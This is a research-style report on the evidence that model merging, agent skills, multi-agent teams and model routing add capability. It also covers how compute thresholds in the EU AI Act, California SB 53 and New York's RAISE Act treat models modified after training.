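The best evidence for merging comes from people who chose the parts carefully or designed them to fit together. Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI wanted a model that could do mathematics in Japanese. They started with one model fluent in Japanese and two good at mathematics in English, all fine-tuned from the same base model. An evolutionary algorithm tried many ways of merging them, kept those that did best on a set of Japanese mathematics questions, then varied those and tried again. On separate test questions, the best merged model got 52% right, compared with 30% for the best of the three original models.

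This is a much stronger result than a high place on the leaderboard, because solving a word problem in Japanese takes both skills and none of the parent models had enough of both. The test questions also differed from those used to guide the search.

The search takes far more computation than an ordinary merge. Mencattini and colleagues estimate that scoring the candidates in a 1,000-trial search took about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, and that the whole procedure would take more than a month on a single gaming graphics card. They suggest this is why evolved merges never appeared on public leaderboards. Their method, MERGE³, cuts the computation for scoring to about a fiftieth by testing each candidate on a small sample of the questions and estimating its results on the rest. They used it to merge a mathematics model with models for several languages, and accuracy was 10 to 20% higher than with standard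 merging methods. A merge of Italian, English, German and Dutch models beat the individual models by up to 19% on a science test.

These comparisons are with the parents and other merges. Liu and colleagues' question also applies here, because the search needs examples of the target task, and someone could fine-tune the mathematics model on them instead. Sakana's search used about 1,000 Japanese questions, ten times as many as Liu and colleagues needed to train an adapter that matched their best merge of community adapters.

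### Chimera and FlexOlmo

TNG, a German consulting firm, has merged much larger models, with 671 billion weights each. Its Chimera models combine versions of DeepSeek's V3, which answers directly, and R1, which reasons at length first. TNG reported that the first Chimera reasoned about as well as R1 while writing around 40% less text. So the merge made R1's reasoning ability cheaper to use but didn't extend it.

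TNG (2025) announced that the Chimera models had processed over a trillion tokens (words and word fragments) by December 2025, so people evidently found them useful. This is the most successful case of an outsider merging large models. It fits the forecast of shared foundations well, because TNG assembled the models entirely from parts that DeepSeek had trained.

FlexOlmo, which the research institute Ai2 introduced in 2025, comes closer to real modularity because its parts are designed to be combined. Each owner of private data trains a new expert on that data alongside a frozen copy of a public model. Because every expert trains with the same frozen model, separately trained experts can work together in one mixture-of-experts system. An owner can later withdraw an expert without anyone retraining the rest.

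Ai2 tested systems of up to 37 billion weights on 31 tasks. Adding the separately trained experts improved on the public model by 41% on average, and the combined model beat earlier merging methods by about 10%. It also beat an ordinary mixture of experts that Ai2 trained on all the data together, using the same amount of computing. This last comparison matters most because it tests separate training against the integrated alternative.

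The combined system is several times the size of the public model, so part of the 41% gain may come from size. Ai2 also designed the scheme, assembled the datasets that stood in for private ones and trained all the experts itself, so the experiment didn't test whether independent organisations would follow the same rules and keep their experts up to date when the public model changes.

### Merging inside large developers

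Large developers also merge models trained for different jobs, as well as averaging several attempts at the same job. Cohere built Command A, its 2025 model with 111 billion weights, by training separate copies for areas such as code, mathematics and multilingual work, then merging them into one model and training it further. Liu and colleagues cite Command A as an example of how merging lets several branches of development proceed in parallel. A team working on code doesn't have to wait for the mathematics team or worry about breaking its results.

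Ai2 used a simpler approach for Olmo 3 in late 2025, running one stage of the 32-billion-weight model's training twice and merging the two versions before the next stage. Crisostomi writes that developers also average successive snapshots of the same model during initial training. This can speed up learning early on, or replace the usual practice of gradually shrinking the adjustments towards the end. Developers can also merge a specialised model with its own base to restore general skills that fine-tuning damaged. Researchers have done this to help a model fine-tuned on animal sounds follow instructions again.

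An organisation that merges its own models avoids most of the problems that hub users face. It knows which data went into each part, can stop training at the best point for merging and can fine-tune the result afterwards. If merging methods improve, such organisations will benefit at least as much as hub users. Progress in merging is therefore poor evidence that capability will come from outsiders, since it could just as easily improve single releases.

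### When a combination adds ability

A merge can beat both its parents on a test without being able to do anything new. Mencattini and colleagues' method models the chance of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where s is higher when the model has the abilities a question calls for and lower when the question is hard. They assume that a merge's abilities are a weighted combination of its parents'. Suppose half of a test is about law and half about chemistry. One parent has s = 4 on the law questions and s = −2 on the chemistry, and the other parent has the reverse. Each gets 98% on its own subject and 12% on the other, or 55% overall. An equal merge has s = 1 on everything and scores 73%.

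The merge would rank well above both parents overall, but it would do worse at law than one parent and worse at chemistry than the other. A program that sent each question to the right parent would score 98%. Merging here only combines abilities the parents already had, with some loss. It can still be worthwhile, because one merged model takes less memory than two and needs no router.

A combination shows new ability only on a task that none of its parts does well alone. The clearest cases are tasks that need several skills in the same answer, and the best example so far is solving math problems in Japanese. Closely related parts can also improve one another, as Liu and colleagues' purpose-made adapters did, and FlexOlmo suggests that training parts to fit a common model preserves more of what each has learned. In all these cases, researchers chose or trained the parts to be combined.

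Parts from a hub are seldom planned that way. Someone with 100 examples of a task should normally train a new adapter first, and use other people's adapters only if they improve on it.

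## How much tools, skills and teams of agents add

Hub counts and merge leaderboards would not show capability shifting into tools, written instructions and programs that coordinate agents, because none of these changes a model's weights. Researchers can look for such a shift by keeping the model fixed and changing the tools, instructions or programs around it.

### From compound systems to two million skills

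In a 2024 article that AIhub republished, Zaharia and colleagues predicted that compound AI systems would probably remain the best way to get results from AI, even as models kept improving. They cited self-driving cars as a field that had already adopted such systems.

Standard formats then made such systems easier to build. In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for connecting models to tools, and later donated it to a Linux Foundation project, according to Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics*. By May 2026 all the major AI vendors supported it, gentic.news reports. Anthropic introduced agent skills in October 2025.

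Nobody has a reliable count of MCP servers. Reports conflict on the size of the official registry, which the maintainers announced on the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2025). gentic.news gives 9,652 servers on May 24, 2026, while Digital Applied's *MCP Server Ecosystem Tracker* (2026), published a day later, gives about 2,000. Dominion Observatory's *The State of MCP* (2026), a census by a little-known publisher, found 22,561 servers in June after removing duplicates across the main registries. About 46% of them were tools for software developers.

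Skills are far more numerous. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,014,000 in the spring of 2026, up from about 37,000 in January, with 1.77 million coming from marketplaces. The researchers removed duplicates within each source but not between sources, so the number of distinct skills is lower. They could download only 767,430. The median instruction file is about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages. Files this short are easy to write, so the number of skills, like the number of models, is weak evidence of capability.

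### What a good skill adds

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist one to four hours. An agent tried each task three times with the relevant skills and three times without them, and a program checked the results. The researchers required skills to give general guidance for a class of problems and rejected any that gave away a task's solution.

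The test covered 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software around the model. Skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

That is a large effect for a few pages of text, but it probably overstates what a good skill would add to a typical task, because the researchers had rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also ran no control in which agents received irrelevant text of the same length. When Liu and colleagues ran a similar control on community adapters, random numbers worked almost as well as the adapters themselves. Irrelevant text seems much less likely to match skills, which raised the pass rate on one task from 1.9% to 94.4%, but the control would still be useful.

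Skills helped most in natural science, by 28.8 points, and least in software engineering (11.6) and mathematics (9.7). Li and colleagues think this is because models have already learned more about programming and mathematics in training. Skills of compact or standard length added about 20 points, while longer, comprehensive documentation added 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills made the agents worse, sometimes by steering them away from a simpler method that worked.

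The harness also affected pass rates. With skills, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 61.2% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code and 53.1% in OpenHands, an open-source harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored eight points higher in Google's harness than in OpenHands. These two results fit the integration forecast that a developer's own software will get the most from its model. GPT-5.5's results don't fit, because with skills it scored about the same in both harnesses, and without them it scored nearly five points higher in OpenHands.

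### Finding a skill, or writing one

In the main SkillsBench test, the agent was given the right skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports tests under harder conditions, using 84 of the SkillsBench tasks and a collection of 34,000 skills. In some runs the agent had to decide whether to load the right skills, and in others it also had to pick them from among distracting ones. Performance dropped substantially across these settings, although the right skills were always available. Two million skills are in circulation, so finding the right one may be a bigger obstacle than writing it.

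Li and colleagues had three agents write their own skills for each task, instead of searching for existing ones, and then solve the task using only those skills. All three scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while curated skills raised their scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points. Some agents never opened the skills they had written, some used up effort on writing that they needed for the task, and some followed instructions that were wrong but confidently worded.

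*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a milder result from an earlier version of the benchmark, where self-written skills lowered scores by an average of 1.3 points across seven combinations of agent and model. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers replaced some tasks and changed others, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But in both versions, agents gained nothing from writing their own instructions. This suggests that the people who wrote the curated skills supplied knowledge the models lacked or couldn't reliably put into words. If so, skills are better evidence that outsiders can add capability than hub adapters are.

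### Why budgets have to match

A team of agents usually makes many more model calls than one agent does, and repetition alone can improve results. Suppose a model answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its mistakes on repeated attempts are independent. Asking it five times and taking the majority answer raises the score to 68%. A five-agent team that scores 68% does no better than asking the one model five times. If a program can check each answer, as it often can with code, one success in five attempts is enough, and the same model could reach 99%. In practice, models tend to repeat their mistakes, so the gains would be smaller.

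Equal spending can mean equal tokens, money or time, and these can favour different systems. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of a system that coordinates coding agents, considers whether paying for coordination is more cost-effective than moving to a larger model, and makes no equal-token comparison. The cost question is sensible for a customer, but answering it doesn't show whether the teamwork itself added anything.

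### Teams that help and teams that hurt

The Google-led study *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. In the first kind, agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned the work. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined a coordinator with debate. The 2026 revision covers nine models and 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark.

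| Type of task | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. Financial analysis divides well among agents, since one can read company filings while another reads the news, but building in Minecraft doesn't. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, and only the third agent did necessary work.

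Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Single agents were below that threshold in finance and above it in Minecraft, so either the threshold or divisibility could explain those two extreme cases. They were also below it on the command-line tasks, but teams gained almost nothing there, so room for improvement isn't enough by itself. The threshold correctly predicted 94% of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark in software engineering and command-line work. But under the researchers' stricter checks, the evidence that extra agents help less as the single agent's success rate rises is only suggestive.

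The budgets may not have been quite equal. The researchers report the same total of reasoning tokens for all systems, but they also report that teams with a coordinator had nearly the same success rate as single agents and about a third as many successes per thousand tokens. Both can't be true if the figures cover the same tokens. If teams used more tokens, the comparison favored them, and their lack of an average advantage is stronger evidence against them.

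The newest models in the main experiment date from 2025, so if the threshold is real, more tasks are probably above it by now.

### Combining several firms' models

A team can also draw on models from different companies, which may have different strengths. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (2025) and similar work present this as a way to outperform the best single model. In that paper, four models working together matched or beat the best of the four on three benchmarks, but they scored lower than they would have if the team had always chosen the best of their answers.

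Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI made a more careful comparison in *TRINITY*. They trained a small coordinator to choose among seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. At each of up to five turns, the coordinator picks a model and tells it to plan the work, do it or check it. They compared this system with single models that got either five times the usual token limit or five rounds of reviewing their own answers.

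TRINITY scored higher, but sometimes only slightly. On a set of mathematics problems it scored 88.0%, compared with about 86.4% for Gemini with the larger token limit, as calculated from the reported error reduction. A higher limit also doesn't make a model use the extra tokens, and the researchers had set reasoning effort to minimal by default.

Xu and colleagues also tested how much it helps to mix models from different companies. They kept the planning, working and checking roles but gave them all to one model. With GPT-5 in every role, the system averaged 66.0% over four benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for the full mix of models. On one reasoning benchmark, though, Gemini in every role beat the full mix by more than two points.

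Kim and colleagues found less benefit in a small trial of 13 mixed teams doing web research. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model. Teams without a coordinator gained 2 points from mixing, largely because of the stronger model in each. Sakana trained its coordinator on each model's strengths, which may explain much of the difference in results.

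Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu-Ultra plans a workflow of up to five steps and assigns each step to a model. It beat the best of those models on 7 of 11 benchmarks, tied on 1 and lost on 3. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, it scored 73.7%, compared with 69.2% for Opus 4.8.

These comparisons don't control for budget, and most of the single models' scores come from their developers, who may have used different harnesses. The cheaper version, Fugu, sends each request to one model. It scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, ten points below what Anthropic's model reportedly scores alone, so routing requests among models can work less well than always using the same good one.

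In one of Sakana's experiments, each system made 123 successive changes to a program that trains a small language model, trying to lower the model's prediction error. The number of changes was equal, but Fugu-Ultra could use several models to plan each one. Its error averaged 0.9774 over three runs, against 0.9781 for the best single model, a difference smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Fugu-Ultra had a clearer lead in writing a program to work out the reading order of scattered characters in classical Japanese letters, scoring 0.776 against 0.642.

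In September, Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) announced a cheaper system that uses more open models and a stronger one that the company says doesn't depend on the frontier models it coordinates. The patchwork AGI hypothesis requires that a network can do what none of its members can, and these systems are weak evidence for that until someone tests them against single models with the same spending.

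### Do add-ons favour strong models or weak ones?

Plugins might multiply what a model can do, in which case the strongest models would gain most and large developers would keep their lead. Or they might supply what weaker models lack, so that a cheap model with good add-ons could replace an expensive one. SkillsBench allows a rough test, because Li and colleagues ran 15 models in the same harness, OpenHands. Sorting those models by their scores without skills and averaging them in groups of five gives:

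| Group | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest five | 42.8% | 55.1% | 12.3 |
| Middle five | 31.8% | 50.8% | 19.0 |
| Weakest five | 22.3% | 38.3% | 16.0 |

With skills, the strongest group improved by a factor of 1.3 and the weakest by 1.7, whereas multiplication would have improved every group by about the same factor. Skills cut the gap between the strongest and middle groups from 11 points to about 4. The open-weight model GLM 5.1 reached 58.4% with skills, above GPT-5.5's 51.5% without them.

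These results suggest that a customer can replace a strong model without skills with a weaker one that has them, but there are two limits. First, the weaker model has to be good enough to follow the instructions. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest of the 15, gained only 4.1 points, and without it the weakest group would have gained as much as the middle one. Second, strong models can use skills too, so skills don't make a weaker model the best available. GPT-5.5 with skills scored 67.3%, still about nine points ahead of GLM 5.1.

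### Whether the gains last

People can keep using a skill with a new base model, but it may help less. SkillsBench includes two pairs of successive models in the same harness. Skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's score by 11.1 points and Opus 4.8's by 8.4, but they raised MiniMax M2.7's by 16.8 and that of its successor, M3, by 23.3. In both pairs, the old model with skills outscored the new one without them. A single upgrade therefore didn't make the skills obsolete, but larger upgrades might, and two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

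If skills add least in programming and mathematics because developers have trained models heavily on both, then the gains in other fields should shrink as training expands to cover them. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends watching compound systems for early signs of what frontier models will later do. That advice makes sense only if models tend to become able to do alone what they first did with added parts.

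Routing systems can keep up with new models by adding them to their pool. Fugu's coordinator has a separate output for each model it can choose, so adding one presumably takes some retraining, but far less than training a frontier model. Sakana AI compares Fugu-Ultra's gains in coding to those from one new generation of models. A lead of that size would last only until the next generation, unless the new model was added to the pool, which depends on its developer making it available. Sakana left out Claude Fable 5 and Mythos Preview because it considered neither publicly accessible. It reports that Fugu-Ultra, which draws on models from three companies, performed roughly as well as the two excluded models.

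## Compute thresholds when capability is added after training

Skills, tools and coordinating programs can improve a system without further training. But the laws that single out the most powerful AI models do so mainly by how much computation went into training them. These laws can cover a firm that retrains someone else's model on a huge scale, but they don't cover most of the other things people do to a model after its release.

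### What a threshold is for

Regulators can't examine millions of models, most of them harmless, so they need an easy way to find the few that deserve attention. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best available measure for this. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Developers can estimate the compute before training begins, and outsiders can check the estimate. Developers can't test a model until it exists, and the results depend on which tests they run and how hard they try.

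Heim and Koessler want to use the compute threshold as a first filter that leads to notification and testing, with the test results determining the precautions. They don't claim that compute measures danger. It is acceptable for the filter to flag some harmless models, because this leads to some paperwork and a round of tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and modification after training makes such misses more likely.

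### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The provider (whoever the law holds responsible for the model) must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, track serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission won't accept good safeguards as a reason.

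The Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes its provider, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this. According to the text PPC Land (2025) reproduced, a modifier becomes the provider only if the change is significant for the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

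California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes initial training plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". Developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Those that reach only the compute threshold must publish a basic transparency report, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

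The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect in January 2027 and uses almost the same definition of a frontier model. The definition counts later training, so it seems to cover companies that modify existing models. But the Act's duties fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has personally used enough computing power to meet the threshold. If a firm adds 10²⁵ operations to another company's model, which took 1.5 × 10²⁶, the result is a frontier model. On a literal reading, the firm still isn't a frontier developer, because it supplied only a tenth of the required amount. The opposite reading is also possible, because the definition refers to a total that includes the original run. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers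 them.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Later training counts towards the total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When a modifier takes on the duties | Usually above a third of the original compute | Clearly only if the modifier itself uses more than 10²⁶ | Same as California |
| Duties apply from | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

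The New York law also requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model. But large developers decide what counts as substantial and need only explain their method in a published framework.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended its AI Act in 2026 without changing its compute thresholds. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk systems and a ban on apps that make sexual images of people without their consent, but no threshold changes. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The guidelines specify that the higher figure applies.

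New York narrowed its law. The original version covered any model made from a frontier model by distillation, which means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another. That clause directly addressed capability that passes from one model to another without a large training run. Cooley reports that the March 2026 amendments removed it, along with a test based on the cost of training.

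No federal law sets a compute threshold. The newsletter Transformer reviewed three major proposals in Congress in December 2026 and found that none would override stronger state laws, so the definitions in California and New York would probably survive. One of the three, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The reach of that liability would depend on who counts as the developer of a modified model.

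### What a modification costs

The guidelines give a standard approximation for the training compute of a large language model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to run the token through the model and about four more to calculate the adjustments to the weights. The table uses this estimate for a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens.

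| Action | Operations | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Train the base model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Reach the one-third line | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Fine-tune every weight on a billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.007% |
| Train a LoRA adapter on the same tokens, at two thirds of the compute | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% |
| Average five such models | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | Practically zero |
| Write an agent skill | 0 | 0 |

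Full fine-tuning leaves P unchanged, so the one-third rule depends only on the number of training tokens. To cross the threshold, a modifier of this model would have to train it on more than 5 trillion tokens, 5,000 times the one billion in the example. A billion tokens is already a large dataset for a hobbyist or a small firm, so the rule exempts nearly everyone who posts derivatives on a hub.

The Commission intended most of this. It acknowledges in the guidelines that few current modifications may meet the criterion, which it describes as "primarily forward-looking". It chose a proportion rather than a fixed number because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would be stricter on people who modify large models.

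When a modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original is officially a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10²³ if it isn't. (A model above 10²³ operations that can generate language usually counts as general-purpose.) For an original that took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ if the modifier knows the figure and 3.3 × 10²² if not, which is 60 times lower. Modifiers therefore face a much stricter test when the original developer keeps its compute secret.

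### Cursor's Composer 2

Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March 2026 that about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If both figures are right, Cursor added about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is three times the original amount and nine times the one-third threshold.

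Reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate attempts, and it's unclear how much of that counts as training under the guidelines. This hardly matters here, because Cursor would reach the threshold even if only a ninth of its compute counted.

The guidelines also require anyone who starts from existing weights to count the compute that produced them. That brings Composer 2's total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cursor would therefore be the provider of a model that the EU presumes to have high-impact capabilities, although Moonshot's original model fell below the threshold. Cursor could still argue that a model made for coding doesn't match the most advanced models overall. The total is only about a quarter of the threshold in the California and New York laws, so those laws wouldn't apply.

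The one-third rule works sensibly here, since it assigns the duties to the firm that did most of the training. But that result depends on Cursor's own rough account of how the training was split. The case also complicates the forecast that a few companies will build foundation models and many others will customise them. Composer 2 is built on another company's base model, but a company that can use three times as much compute as the base's developer is itself a large developer.

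### A chain of modifiers

The rule compares one modification with one original model, so it can fail when several firms modify a model in turn. Suppose a base model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and three unconnected firms each add 30% to the version they receive:

| Version | Total operations | Added by the latest firm |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | – |
| After firm A | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
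| After firm B | 10.1 × 10²⁴ | 30% |
| After firm C | 13.2 × 10²⁴ | 30% |

No firm adds more than a third, but firm B's version crosses the EU's 10²⁵ threshold and firm C's has more than twice the compute of the base. If "original model" means the first one in the chain, each firm can add 1.8 × 10²⁴, and the total crosses the threshold one step later, when firm C brings it to 11.4 × 10²⁴. Either way, the presumption applies to a model for which nobody is clearly responsible, because the base developer released a model below the threshold and none of the modifiers became a provider under the criterion.

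The guidelines allow compute estimates to be off by 30%, so a modifier that reports using 30% of the original compute may have used 39%.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that firm B's change was significant. It can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. To do either, it must know that the model exists and how it was made.

Such chains are probably rare for now. Each link would cost about $2.5 million on a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Model families on Hugging Face can run to five generations, but most links in them cost far less.

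### Merges and distillation

Under the guidelines, the provider of a merged model must count the compute that went into all the weights it combined. The guidelines don't specify how to count a base model that several of the combined models share. For a merge of five fine-tunes of the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example, the total is 6.3 × 10²⁴ if the base counts once, which is below the EU threshold, and 3.2 × 10²⁵ if it counts once for each fine-tune, which is more than three times the threshold. Counting it once makes more sense because the base was trained only once.

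It's also unclear whether the training of the other parent models counts as part of "the modification". If it doesn't, no merge will ever reach the one-third threshold. If it does, someone who averaged Kimi K2.5 with a heavily retrained relative could become a provider with a few minutes' work and almost no compute. Most merges of public models add little ability, so this reading would burden many people for little benefit.

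With distillation, the compute count is likely to be too low. Suppose a teacher model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train and uses 100 billion weights for each token. A developer trains a student model on 10 billion tokens of the teacher's text, which took about two operations per weight per token to generate. Under the guidelines, the teacher adds only those 2 × 10²¹ operations to the student's count, or nothing if the text is publicly available. The student may learn much of what the teacher learned, but the amount added to its count is less than a ten-thousandth of the teacher's training compute.

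### Compute-equivalent gain

Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain and colleagues proposed a way to compare such improvements in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). The compute-equivalent gain of an improvement is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same increase in performance without it. So

effective compute = training compute × compute-equivalent gain

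A model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations that receives a fivefold gain performs like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁵, which is two and a half times the EU's threshold. The EU still counts it as being at half the threshold.

A review of published results covered tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase would have. When a technique involved fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

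These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers build many of the same techniques into models before release. Each gain also applies only to the benchmark used to measure it. A web browser helps a model answer questions about recent events but may not improve its logical reasoning. Two fivefold gains don't necessarily combine into a 25-fold gain, since both may correct the same mistakes. So no single multiplier could convert a model's training compute into a fair measure of what it can do with add-ons.

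Compute is even harder to count for systems that coordinate several models. Sakana AI's Fugu-Ultra, for example, doesn't merge its member models' weights, so the guidelines' rule on merged weights doesn't obviously apply to it. Its coordinator is also far smaller than the models it calls.

### More computation at the time of use

A user can also improve results by letting a model work longer on each problem. This is inference compute, the computation a trained model uses to produce answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb:

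effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

Since an order of magnitude is a factor of ten, using ten times the inference compute is equivalent to using about five times (10^0.7) the training compute, the same gain as in the previous example. Ord's own example is a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute. The formula gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10²⁶ operations, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. Estimates in the studies behind the 0.7 range from 0.5 to 1, so the result could lie between 10²⁶ and 10²⁸. Even the lowest result equals California's threshold, although the model's training compute is only a tenth of the EU's threshold.

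With many methods, more inference eventually stops helping until researchers find a better method. The benefit is largest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. The user also pays for the extra compute every time, so a small group could afford it for only a few important problems. That could still be dangerous if one of those problems is how to break into a power grid.

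Ord wrote when large developers seemed to be getting little from bigger pretraining runs. OpenAI's loss record shows that pretraining began improving quickly again in 2026, so training compute may be more informative now than Ord expected. But the loophole exists whenever extra inference can replace some training, even if pretraining is still improving.

One fix would be to count inference compute too. Ord objects that regulators would then be classifying uses of a model rather than the model itself, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Ord instead proposes a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ operations for models that their developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning. This would be workable, but by late 2026 most serious models would probably have been trained this way, so the effect would be close to lowering the threshold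 for all models.

Inference during training is less of a problem in the EU. If a developer uses a model to write private training data, the guidelines count that computation toward the threshold, even for text the developer throws away.

### Closing the loopholes one at a time

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) proposes keeping compute thresholds but adjusting the compute count for techniques that reduce the training a model needs. The paper partly addresses a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but its proposals could apply to any compute threshold.

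- **Fine-tuning.** It would count once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. In the data they examined, performance improved by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, at 14.4%.
- **Reusing a model to train another.** The count would allow for savings of up to a factor of ten, so a distilled model that took 2 × 10²⁴ operations might count as 2 × 10²⁵.
- **Expanding a model.** Developers can enlarge a trained model and continue from there, which saves 20 to 76% of the compute.
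- **Extra inference.** Using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount usually saves a factor of about 100 in training. This broadly agrees with Ord's rule.

These adjustments would make it harder for a large developer to stay under a threshold through clever accounting, but they would do little about ordinary modifiers. The billion-token fine-tune in the earlier table would have to be more than 2,000 times larger to reach 15%. David Noel Ng topped a leaderboard with a model he expanded by repeating seven of its layers, which required no training.

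The adjustments also require numbers that nobody knows well. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that weren't designed to measure such savings. A regulator that assumed a tenfold saving for every distilled model would flag many weak ones, because some student models learn much less from their teachers than others.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, set a fixed threshold. It would have covered new models made by fine-tuning a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. That is 30% of the training compute of a base model at the bill's 10²⁶ threshold, but only 3% for one trained with 10²⁷ operations. Unlike the Commission's proportional threshold, a fixed one gets stricter relative to the base model as base models grow.

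### Changes that hardly use compute

Some techniques would fall outside almost any compute count. Knowledge editing changes selected weights to replace a particular fact or association. Activation steering adjusts the numbers that pass between layers while the model runs, without changing the weights. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites an argument by Hacker and Holweg that the one-third rule may miss both, even though they can alter a model's behaviour substantially.

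The taxonomy describes 48 techniques by what they change, why someone uses them, what data they need, how long the change lasts, how much of the model it affects and what kind of model they suit. A LoRA adapter, for example, makes a lasting change to the weights in a detachable part of the model. It needs a small set of labelled examples and is used to specialise a model with little compute. Retrieval, which gives the model documents to read, changes only the model's context.

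A shared vocabulary like this would help regulators ask modifiers for a precise account of what they did, because the term "fine-tuning" is too imprecise. It can't replace a threshold, because it classifies techniques and not their results. Two adapters could have identical entries in all six categories even if one taught a model French cooking and the other taught it virology. Afdideh and colleagues treat whether a change needs fresh approval as a separate question that depends partly on the system's purpose and risks.

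### Whether compute is still a useful filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Pistillo and Villalobos quote Hooker's complaint that many improvements are "completely ignored by compute thresholds" because they don't add to total training compute. Better data and methods let small models outperform older large ones, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated.

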